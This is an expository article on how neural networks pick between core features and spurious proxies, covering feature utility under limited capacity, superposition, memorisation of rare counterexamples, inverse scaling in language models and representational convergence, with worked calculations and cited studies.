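If each feature had a single number for its *feature strength*, one could forecast which of two features a classifier would follow after training on data where they always agreed. For a simple linear classifier, such a score follows from a short calculation. Suppose colour moves an input by the vector a for red and −a for blue, and shape moves it by b for a square and −b for a circle. All the training examples are red squares or blue circles, so their averages are a + b and −a − b. A classifier that compares an input with these two averages scores it along the direction a + b. A red circle lies at a − b, and its score is

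(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

When the features conflict, the classifier follows colour if |a|² is larger and shape if |b|² is larger, so the squared length of each vector is that feature's strength. If a has length 3, b has length 1 and the two are at right angles, a red circle, whose features conflict, scores 8 and a red square, whose features agree, scores 10. The classifier is therefore almost as confident in the first case as in the second. The score also implies a consistent ranking, so if colour is stronger than shape and shape is stronger than texture, colour must be stronger than texture.

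If the classifier corrects for how much each feature varies within a class, as the optimal linear classifier does, multiplying a feature by ten no longer changes its strength, because its shift and scatter grow by the same factor. For independent features, strength then depends only on predictivity, which fits the small bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear models. The formula also assumes that the vectors a and b stay fixed, but training a whole network changes how its inner layers encode colour and shape, so strengths calculated beforehand may not predict the outcome.

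### Real images in which the easy feature is worse

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested for this kind of preference in tasks where fine texture matters, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They separated each image into components of different spatial frequency. Low-frequency components vary slowly across the image and include shading and camera effects, while high-frequency components carry fine detail.

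In the first test, the researchers removed one frequency component at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. Networks trained on the full images depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. The gain on ordinary images was only 0.6% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in which overall shape is more informative.

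The rise in accuracy on ordinary test images is the more informative result, because removing information cannot improve a statistically optimal classifier. The original networks must therefore have been using the available information badly. The largest gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Şirin and colleagues chose how many components to remove using accuracy on the same validation images they report, although they say separate test images gave similar results. When the researchers blurred the images, which damages fine detail, removing low frequencies raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Large pretrained models could reduce the reliance on low frequencies, but some of them had it too.

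### Easy features inside the network

Easy features can dominate a network's inner layers even when the network learns the hard ones equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network with two outputs on lists of 32 ones and zeros. They trained the first output to give the value of one input, which is easy, and the second to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which is hard. Both outputs became perfectly accurate on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

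Gradient starvation cannot fully explain this imbalance. Each feature had its own output and error, so learning the easy feature did not remove the training signal for the hard one. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute a hard feature through many intermediate steps, which leave traces that a search for the finished feature misses. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished. A feature's frequency also mattered, as one present in 10% of the examples took up less of the representation than an equally difficult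 one present in half of them.

The preference for easily learned features has exceptions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, shape took up most of the representation, although colour was the easiest to learn and shape the hardest. Plain convolutional networks, which lack the ResNet's layer-skipping connections, favoured colour. Some combinations of optimiser and dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, also produced a slight preference for the hard feature.

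A feature's share of the representation is therefore poor evidence of how much the network relies on it. In the experiment with ones and zeros, one of the network's two outputs depended completely on the hard feature, yet that feature barely affected the main pattern of activity in the last hidden layer. The imbalance could still affect later training. If someone trained a new classifier on that layer using data in which the two features agreed, the easy feature would start with the larger amplitude, and by the calculation above a simple linear classifier would rely on it.

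## What a network with too little capacity leaves out

The networks in the previous section had room for both features and usually relied on the easier one. A smaller network may not have room for every useful feature, so training also determines which ones it omits. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which features a simple linear network omits, then test the same idea on language models.

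### Ranking features by utility

Their linear network learns several tasks at once. All the tasks share a hidden layer of N units (its *width*), and each task has its own output that combines those units. The right answers for a task depend on several independent features, and no two tasks share a feature. The hidden layer can hold N features. Omitting one raises the squared error on its task by the feature's variance, λ. The average error over all the data therefore rises by λ times π, the share of training examples that belong to the task. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's *utility*:

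u = πλ.

The network provably minimises its error by keeping the N features with the highest utility. For example, suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and each task has five features with variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

| Width | Feature added at this width | Utility | Common task explained | Rare task explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 | 68% | 0% |
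| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 | 93% | 0% |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 | 97% | 0% |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 | 97% | 68% |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 | 100% | 68% |
| 7 | Rare task, second | 0.013 | 100% | 85% |

The rare task gets its first feature only at width 5, because that feature's utility of 0.05 is lower than that of the common task's fourth feature (0.95/16, or about 0.059) but higher than that of the common task's fifth (0.95/25, or 0.038). A network of width 4 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, although it would explain 97% of that task if trained on nothing else. Near such a threshold, a small change in the data can change which features the network learns. If the rare task supplied 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.06, just above the 0.05875 of the common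 task's fourth feature, and a network of width 4 would learn it.

Complexity also lowers utility, because a complex task spreads its variance over many features and each one contributes little. When Huang and colleagues made the rarest tasks the most complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which wider networks picked up features, but utility still did.

In the main experiment, networks of various widths trained on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps, and their errors closely matched the ranking. Training for ten times as long did not help the networks learn the tasks they had left out. The linear model in the previous section, by contrast, needed only more training to switch to the core feature.

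### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best solution for a given width, but training also has to reach that solution. In one of the experiments, the rarest task made up only 0.25% of the examples. Between one rare example and the next, the network goes through many updates for common tasks, which can undo what it learned from the rare one.

Huang and colleagues show that the common tasks affect the weights only through the part of those tasks that the network has not yet learned. The size of the common tasks' gradient is at most 2√(μ₁δ), where δ is the total utility of the common features still missing and μ₁ is the largest utility of any common feature. In the example above, this limit is 1.29 for a network with only the first common feature, 0.38 for one with the first four, and 0 for one with all five. A wide network can therefore nearly finish learning the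 common tasks, after which they barely change the weights.

Whether a narrow network forgets depends on what happens after a rare example moves the weights. The limit doesn't show that it must forget, because a network that has converged to the best four features for the common task also has zero gradient from that task, even though it lacks the fifth. Suppose the update rotates the direction that holds the weakest common feature by an angle θ towards the rare one. At width 4, the total error rises by (0.059 − 0.050) sin²θ, so further training reverses the rotation. At width 5, the error changes by (0.038 − 0.050) sin²θ, which is a decrease, so further training continues the rotation. The *critical width* for a rare feature is the smallest N at which the Nth largest common utility is no greater than the rare feature's utility. In this example, it is 5.

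A unit can quickly forget a rare task. Huang and colleagues consider a single unit and two tasks, each with one equally variable feature. They calculate that every update on the common task multiplies a small rotation towards the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, 13% of the rotation remains after 100 of these updates and 0.2% after 300.

To test this, they withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. A longer gap meant a larger batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch and lost it again before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what networks of every width had learned by the end, but much more steeply in narrow ones.

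The ranking by utility alone can't explain this result, because the gap doesn't change how often a task appears. However, forgetting may not be the only cause, because a longer gap also means fewer updates that include the rare task, and the researchers capped the size of the gradient in each update. The decline they recorded between batches is more direct evidence of forgetting than the final scores are.

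### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the openly documented OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models read up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, into which the researchers had inserted examples of an artificial task. They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens came before a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, the third token stood for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule.

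The inserted examples appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. When the comparison task appeared about once per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another, while larger models that were no better at predicting ordinary text continued to improve. When it appeared ten to a hundred times per batch, the error followed roughly the same course at every size, so extra capacity only made learning more efficient. Longer gaps between examples again raised the error at the same overall frequency.

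The evidence for interference inside these models is less clear. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the gradient of the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in one with a billion. A positive similarity means that ordinary text slightly helps the task on average, so the smaller model's large swings from batch to batch support the interference account better than its average does. They did not test larger models or much longer training, and they also attribute small models' weaker learning to limited expressive power and inefficient use of data.

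In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold for facts. They trained models from Pythia, another open family, on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. With a larger set of biographies, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of them when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%.

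Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes its total error by storing whatever reduces error most per unit of capacity. For a small model, that is the regularities of web text. Discarding half the biographies, which doubled how often the remaining ones appeared, raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37%. The minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was roughly inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about fourteen times as rare. Recalling a biography only requires storage, but Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with examples of calculating the slope of a line.

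Some evidence also comes from naturally occurring text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at predicting vernacular and non-standard spellings. The comparison was qualitative, and a smaller model was better at predicting some other patterns, such as tabs in narrative text.

### More features than units

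A linear network of width N can hold at most N features, but a nonlinear one can hold more by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this overlap, called *superposition*, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It kept four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

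In the pentagon, each feature's direction is 72° from its neighbours', so the features interfere with one another. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false signals and leaves 0.69 of the true one. But if two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, the readings are only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. The same correction then leaves a signal only for the absent feature. Superposition therefore works well only when features seldom occur together.

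The same arithmetic suggests that a correction large enough for ordinary values lets false signals through at extreme ones. If one feature has the value 5, its two absent neighbours each appear to have the value 1.55, and 1.24 remains after the correction. This follows from the geometry of the toy example, and large networks may store features differently.

Overlap between stored features is different from the interference that Huang and colleagues describe, in which updates for one task overwrite what the network learned from another. Both lessen as the network gets wider.

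Superposition lets a network hold more features, but a network that is too narrow still omits some completely. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks represented more features than they had units but gave the rest almost no weight. Omitting a feature adds a fixed amount to the error, whereas storing it adds errors from overlap that shrink as the network widens. Guo and colleagues calculate that storing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of E log(n/E), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of features and E is the average number present. This gives about 265 for their data, while a linear network would need a width of 10,000. When features differed in frequency, narrow networks were more likely to keep the frequent ones.

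### Features that matter only at extremes

Huang and colleagues did not study extreme inputs, so what follows is an inference from their formula. A feature that matters only on extreme inputs resembles a rare task. If it affects a share q of the examples and changes the right answer by s in each, omitting it adds about qs² to the mean squared error, which is its utility. Rarity lowers this utility, but the large errors at extremes can offset that. A feature that changes the answer by 10 in one example out of a thousand has a utility of 0.1, slightly more than the 0.09 of a feature that moves every answer up or down by 0.3. If the rare feature changes the answer by only 3, its utility is 0.009, and a narrow network would drop it first.

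Whether the rarity of extreme inputs outweighs the larger errors they can cause depends on the shape of the tail. A standard normal variable exceeds 2 in 2.3% of cases and 4 in 0.003%. If one feature changes the answer by 2 above the lower cutoff and another changes it by 4 above the higher one, their utilities (probability times squared change) are 0.09 and 0.0005. If the chance of exceeding a cutoff instead fell as the cube of that cutoff, doubling both the cutoff and the change would only halve the utility. Large errors matter less in classifiers that minimise cross-entropy, because the penalty for a confident wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to the score, not its square. Interference would also make features used only at extremes harder to learn if extreme examples were far apart in training.

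### Features that add almost nothing in training

Huang and colleagues assume in their formula that no feature duplicates another. But a core feature and a proxy that agree in training contain nearly the same information, so once the network has one, adding the other can remove only the error that is left. In the running example, suppose c is the sum of four independent parts with a variance of 0.25 each, and that computing any one part or the proxy p from the raw input takes one unit. A network with one unit has an error of about 0.01 if it uses p and 0.75 if it uses one part of c. With four units it can compute c exactly, but the three extra units together lower the error by only about 0.01. If the network could instead use those three units for features in other tasks that each lowered the error by 0.004, the total error would fall by more, 0.012. The network would then continue to rely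 on p and predict about 0 at c = 3, p = 0.

A network with enough capacity to compute c may still not learn it. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) argues that large networks also discard features that repeat what they have already learned. Its simplest example has positive points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative points at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, and the best one misclassifies whichever point is rarest. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "the first coordinate exceeds 0.5" does as well as any line, so a network that keeps only what it needs drops the second coordinate. If a later task uses only the two positive points and (0, 1), the second coordinate would separate the classes, but a linear classifier that has only the first must get one point wrong.

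Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with another picture, which contained the core feature. The digit was a proxy that matched the label 99% of the time. When they retrained only the last layer on images without this correlation, the networks reached accuracies of 94% on one dataset and 81% on another. Networks trained on uncorrelated images from the start reached 97% and 90%. The proxy therefore kept the first networks from learning part of the core feature, but they still learned most of it.

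Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and Bottou trained four image networks separately on ImageNet, each from a different random starting point. They then combined the networks' outputs and trained a new linear classifier on them to identify species of plants and animals. The classifier reached 46.6% accuracy, compared with 37.3% for one network of the same total size and 37.9% for one a quarter of that size. On ImageNet itself, the combined network and the single large one differed by less than a percentage point. Making one network larger did not improve accuracy on the new task, but training four separately produced features that a single network had missed.

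Yang and colleagues held the total amount of training roughly constant in their experiment. Together, four networks trained for 100,000 steps each reached 42.9% on the species task, compared with 33.7% for one network trained for 450,000 steps. Some of this gain may come from the new classifier having four times as many outputs to work with.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. In their tasks, every omitted feature leaves an error that no other feature can remove, so a wider network can reduce its training error by learning that feature. But if a proxy has already removed nearly all of the training error, learning the core feature can reduce it very little further, however wide the network is.

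## What a network does with spare capacity

A network with room for both the core feature and the proxy may have capacity left over to memorise individual training examples. Examples where the proxy gives the wrong answer normally raise the training error of a rule that follows it. If the network memorises those examples, it can follow the proxy everywhere else and still fit the training data perfectly.

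Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models can do worse on new counterexamples for this reason. In one of their tasks, a network had to tell whether the person in a CelebA portrait had blond hair. Gender is the proxy, because most blond people in the collection are women. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training pictures.

### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues *upweighted* the rare groups to reduce reliance on gender. They sorted the training pictures into four groups by hair colour and gender, then weighted the errors so that each group contributed equally to the total. They used the same weighting for Waterbirds and simulated data. The table gives each model's *worst-group error*, its test error on the group where it does worst.

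| Data | Best small model | Models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% at large widths |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The small models could not fit all the training data. The CelebA network with a width of 1 misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. If such a model had relied on the proxy, it would have misclassified two groups that together made up half of the weighted error. The large models classified every training example correctly and had lower average test error on all three datasets, but they often misclassified new images of blond men and of waterbirds on land.

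The simulation shows why. Each of its 3,000 examples contained 100 core numbers and 100 proxy numbers, and 90% of the examples were in the majority groups, where the proxy agreed with the label. Each core number was +1 or −1, depending on the label, plus noise with a variance of 100. The proxy numbers were generated the same way from the proxy, but with a noise variance of only 1. When the researchers removed the signal from the proxy numbers, larger models had the lowest worst-group error.

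A rule that averages the core numbers gets the sign wrong for 16% of examples, because the average has a standard deviation of 1 around +1 or −1. A rule that averages the proxy numbers almost never misidentifies the proxy, so it fails only on the 10% of examples that are counterexamples.

| | Core rule | Proxy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, unweighted | 16% | 10% |
| Training error, groups weighted equally | 16% | 50% |
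| Examples to memorise, out of 3,000 | about 480 | 300 |
| Share to memorise if the groups are the same size | 16% | 50% |

When the groups have equal weight, a model that cannot memorise its training examples does better with the core rule. With enough capacity to memorise, a model reaches zero training error with either rule, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training then favours the one that leaves fewer examples to memorise, which here is the proxy rule.

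Larger models had higher worst-group error only when the majority group was large enough and the proxy was informative enough relative to the core feature. With equal groups, the large models did better than all the small ones. The researchers measured relative informativeness as the ratio of the noise variance of the core numbers to that of the proxy numbers, and this ratio is 100 in the example above. Larger size increased worst-group error only when the ratio was 1 or more. Counting the examples to memorise gives a threshold of about 2, although this ignores rules that combine both features.

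Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the argument for linear classifiers. Each example has one number for the core feature, one for the proxy and many random numbers unrelated to the label. The random numbers of any two examples form vectors at nearly right angles, so a classifier can change its answer on one example alone by putting weight on that example's vector. Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin classifier, which fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising an example increases this sum, which grows with the number of counterexamples if the classifier uses only the proxy, but with the number of all examples if it uses only the core feature.

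With enough random numbers, the worst-group error is provably at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter when there are none. But the theorem requires a proxy with almost no noise and at most one counterexample in about 2,000 examples, so it does not cover the simulation, where one in ten was a counterexample.

The same theory explains why upweighting fails in large models. The largest-margin classifier depends on the positions of the training examples, not their weights. Discarding majority examples changes this classifier because it removes many of the examples that a network using the core rule would have to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut all four CelebA groups to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small upweighted network's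 but higher than the 4.6% that a large network reached on the full data without upweighting.

A strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorisation harder, also lowered the worst-group error of large models trained with upweighting, but on CelebA a small model still did best.

### Models trained without upweighting

Upweighting requires labelling the proxy in every training example, which is often impractical. Sagawa and colleagues found that without upweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size they tried. In the simulation, the proxy rule has the lower unweighted error even for a model that memorises nothing, which may explain these high errors.

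Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied this case more widely by varying the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. They trained each without upweighting. Some models started from random weights, and others were pretrained on a different dataset. Increasing model size did not raise worst-group error in any comparison. Among pretrained models, it lowered the error on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether the second follows from the first. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for models that started from random weights.

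These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues. A model that already gets half of a group wrong has little room to get worse. The pretrained models may have improved because larger networks usually learn better features during pretraining, rather than because of the extra capacity itself. The networks with random weights had the extra capacity without those features, and they did not improve.

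### Shape and texture in larger vision models

Very large vision models seem to rely more on shape than older ones did, but size is only one of the differences between them. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) tested early models on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A large vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image, followed the shape 55% of the time, while a ResNet-50 did so 26% of the time. But a transformer with about a fifth of the ResNet's parameters reached 29%, and there was no overall relation between size and shape preference.

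According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), Dehghani and colleagues scaled transformers up until they preferred shape about as much as people do. In the paper's own comparison, CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, relied less on texture than models trained on labelled pictures. Larger models often also train on different data, so the rise in shape preference cannot be attributed to capacity alone.

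Kim and colleagues had found flaws in the usual test, so they built a new one from 6,000 images that isolated shape or texture and measured how highly a model ranked the right label for each. ResNet-50 relied on shape and texture about equally. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained models, relied more on shape at every size tested. In both families, the more accurate models were more sensitive to both shape and texture, so their higher accuracy did not come from discarding texture.

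Kim and colleagues also reduced the capacity of trained ResNets by storing their weights with 2 to 32 bits each. On the new test, models with fewer bits were less sensitive to both shape and texture and had a weaker preference for shape. On the older test, the preference for shape rose as the models got worse. The new test has a limitation too, because recognising isolated texture doesn't show what a model does when texture and shape conflict.

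### Language models and strong associations

The memorisation argument applies to models that fit every training example. Large language models don't fit every example in pretraining, since nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text. But a larger language model can still do worse than a smaller one if it has learned a common association more strongly. Researchers call a decline in performance with size *inverse scaling*.

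In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested this with Python, a programming language which lets programmers swap the names of two built-in functions. After the line "len, print = print, len", "print" measures an object's length and "len" displays the object. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code, put a swap like this at the top of each, and compared the probabilities that models gave to two continuations. One used the swapped names correctly, and the other was the original code, which was now wrong.

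Every model preferred the original code every time, so accuracy was zero at every size. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families, the preference generally grew with size, meaning the larger models were more confident in their mistakes. In CodeGen, a family trained on code, the preference stayed roughly flat. The amount of training data also tended to increase with model size, so the test does not isolate the effect of capacity. When chat models had to choose between the two programs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Two Claude models were right 10–18% of the time, and the larger one did better.

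The usual meaning of "len" is a proxy with almost no counterexamples in training. A model that predicts ordinary code better will tend to give the usual continuation more probability, and a single line redefining it at the top of the program may not outweigh that. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same general explanation, that inverse scaling may occur when a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one.

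The survey's main example shows that a prompt can also create a proxy. In "hindsight neglect", the task is to determine whether a bet was worth taking, based on its expected value. In the prompt's worked examples, the bets worth taking also won, so the outcome predicts the answer equally well. In the test question, the outcome and the expected value disagree. Accuracy was near chance in the models trained with the least compute and fell below chance in those trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations.

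### Distraction by noise in the prompt

Extra features can also make a model more sensitive to mistakes in its prompt. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, analysed simplified transformers that infer a rule from worked examples. In one setting, a model's size determines how many hidden features it can use. The best small model keeps the features with the largest variance, much as in the utility ranking, and larger models add features with lower variance.

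Their formulas imply a trade-off. Suppose the answer is the sum of two independent features with variances of 1 and 0.1, and the prompt contains 20 examples. A smaller model that omits the weaker feature has a squared error of 0.1. A larger model has to estimate that feature's effect from the examples. If it was trained on long prompts, this adds an error of about 0.06 when the labels are exact, so the larger model does better. If the labels contain noise with a variance of 4, the added error is about 0.26, so the smaller model does better.

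Larger models gave too little weight to the prompt in the Python test, but in this analysis larger models give it too much. Shi, Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which larger language models followed wrong labels in a prompt while smaller ones kept to what they had learned in pretraining. Larger models therefore do not always rely more on learned associations. The two results may differ because a list of worked examples is much stronger evidence than one line that swaps two names.

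### What newer models do

Models from 2025 still had trouble when familiar symbols changed meaning. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models short programs and formal rules for running them. Under the ordinary rules, the best models predicted up to 90% of the final values correctly. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed the meaning of familiar operators, so that "+" stood for subtraction, or when the programs became more complex.

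In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by asking only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. Open-source coding models still did especially badly when the language's rules were changed. If "*" and "/" swap meanings, for example, a program that appears to multiply by zero should stop with an error because it now divides by zero.

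Both papers attribute the failures to associations learned in pretraining, but their controls suggest that this is only part of the cause. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the operators with unfamiliar symbols, which have no strong earlier meaning to interfere, so some of the loss must come from the difficulty of applying new rules. The results show that the problem persists in models far more capable than GPT-3, but not that it grows with size.

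Older examples of inverse scaling have partly disappeared. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Performance mostly stayed flat or improved as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning uses more computation per question but doesn't change the model's size, so this result doesn't show how size affects these tasks today.

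Comparing models within one family controls for more of their differences, and the results are mixed. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on software diagrams whose arrows contradicted what the labels would suggest. An arrow might, for instance, make "Animal" a kind of "Dog". In one test, accuracy generally rose with size among Qwen3 models but fell among InternVL3.5 models. In another, most of the larger open models did worse than the 2-billion-parameter ones.

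*To See or To Please* (2026) found that a larger Qwen2.5 model used the image more than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but also gave fabricated answers more often. The larger model's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points higher. A model can therefore use the right evidence more and still make more errors of another kind.

A small model's win over a larger one is not always evidence of a proxy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and found that small models did better on 7.7% of them. It attributes most of the large models' failures to excessive reasoning. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested cases in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one, with both models reasoning step by step in the retest. The smaller model kept its advantage in 40 of 95 cases on BLINK, a test of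 visual perception, but in only 8 of 105 on the MMMU test set, which relies more on knowledge. Some of these advantages would have vanished on any retest, because cases chosen for the smaller model's success include some where it was lucky.

### Whether larger models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If larger models did all come to represent the world in the same way, they might rely less on accidental features of particular datasets.

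Researchers test this by giving two models the same items and comparing their internal activity. One measure, *neighbour overlap*, counts how many of the items closest to a given item are the same in both models. Another, *centred kernel alignment*, compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. Both have tended to rise with model size.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of this rise is an artefact. Even unrelated networks have a baseline similarity score above zero, which depends on their width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If the scores were independent normal noise, the highest would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean with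 144 pairs and 3.5 with 2,304, so deeper models would look more alike by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend with size largely disappeared for centred kernel alignment but remained for neighbour overlap. As models grew, they agreed more on which items are close together, but the distances between those items did not converge in the same way.

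In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. They show that this can happen when researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that some of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing number of spurious correlations. In this debate, "spurious correlations" include chance similarities between activations, which differ from a proxy that predicts the label.

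The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that models agree on neighbours, but this agreement would not show that they use core features. Two networks trained on Waterbirds could agree because both place images of birds on water close together. If the same proxy runs through all the training data, convergence could make models more alike in how much they rely on it.

### When extra capacity helps

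Under the memorisation argument, differences in pretraining, the number of counterexamples and the strength of the proxy could explain why the image results appear to conflict. Let e be the share of training examples that the best core rule gets wrong, and f the share that are counterexamples to the proxy. If the proxy is easy to read, a model that fits every training example has fewer to memorise when it uses the core rule instead of the proxy, provided e is below f.

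Good pretraining lowers e. About 5% of Waterbirds pictures are counterexamples, so using the bird rather than the background would leave a network less to memorise if its features misidentify 3% of the birds, but more if they misidentify 8%. This could explain why Pham and colleagues saw improvement with size only in pretrained models, though neither they nor Sagawa and colleagues tested this explanation. The diversity of the pretraining data may matter as well as the size of the network.

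More counterexamples raise f, and a noisier proxy adds errors that a network using the proxy must also memorise. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives separate evidence from controlled training of language models, where stronger spurious correlations led to more confident false answers that matched the correlation. Training the models to refuse when uncertain did not fix these errors, and probes of their internal states failed to detect them.

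Upweighting rare groups makes the most difference in a model that can't memorise them. A small model may switch to the core feature, while a large one can fit the upweighted examples individually and keep the proxy. Removing majority examples raises f, so it works in large models too.

The comparison of e and f assumes that both features are equally easy to learn, as they were in the simulation. When the proxy is easier to learn, gradient starvation can lead a network to rely on it even if e is below f. Counterexamples with extreme values are probably rarer than ordinary ones, so a large network can memorise the few in its training data and still follow the proxy on new extreme inputs.

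## How the range of the training data changes the feature used

Researchers can try to correct a network's reliance on a proxy by adding training data with larger values of the core feature, or more inputs on which the core feature and the proxy disagree. A short calculation shows that larger values do little to help a model when the two features conflict.

### Larger values and more disagreement

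In the running example the proxy is p = c + e, where c and e are independent and have mean 0. Let c have a variance of 1 and e a variance of 0.09, which is larger than before. The answer y is c plus noise of variance σ². A linear model that gives c the weight w and p the weight v predicts

wc + vp = (w + v)c + ve.

Fitting this model means estimating how y changes with c, which is w + v, and how it changes with e, which is v. The true values are 1 and 0. With n examples, least squares estimates the effect of c with a variance of about σ²/(n Var(c)) and the effect of e with a variance of about σ²/(n Var(e)), because the effect of a quantity is easier to measure when the quantity varies more. The prediction at a test input (c₀, p₀) multiplies these two estimates by c₀ and p₀ − c₀, so the variance of its error is about

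(σ²/n) [c₀²/Var(c) + (p₀ − c₀)²/Var(e)].

The table gives this variance in units of σ²/n.

| Training data | Features agree: c = 3, p = 3 | Features conflict: c = 3, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 109 |
| Spread of c doubled | 2.25 | 102.25 |
| Spread of e doubled | 9 | 34 |

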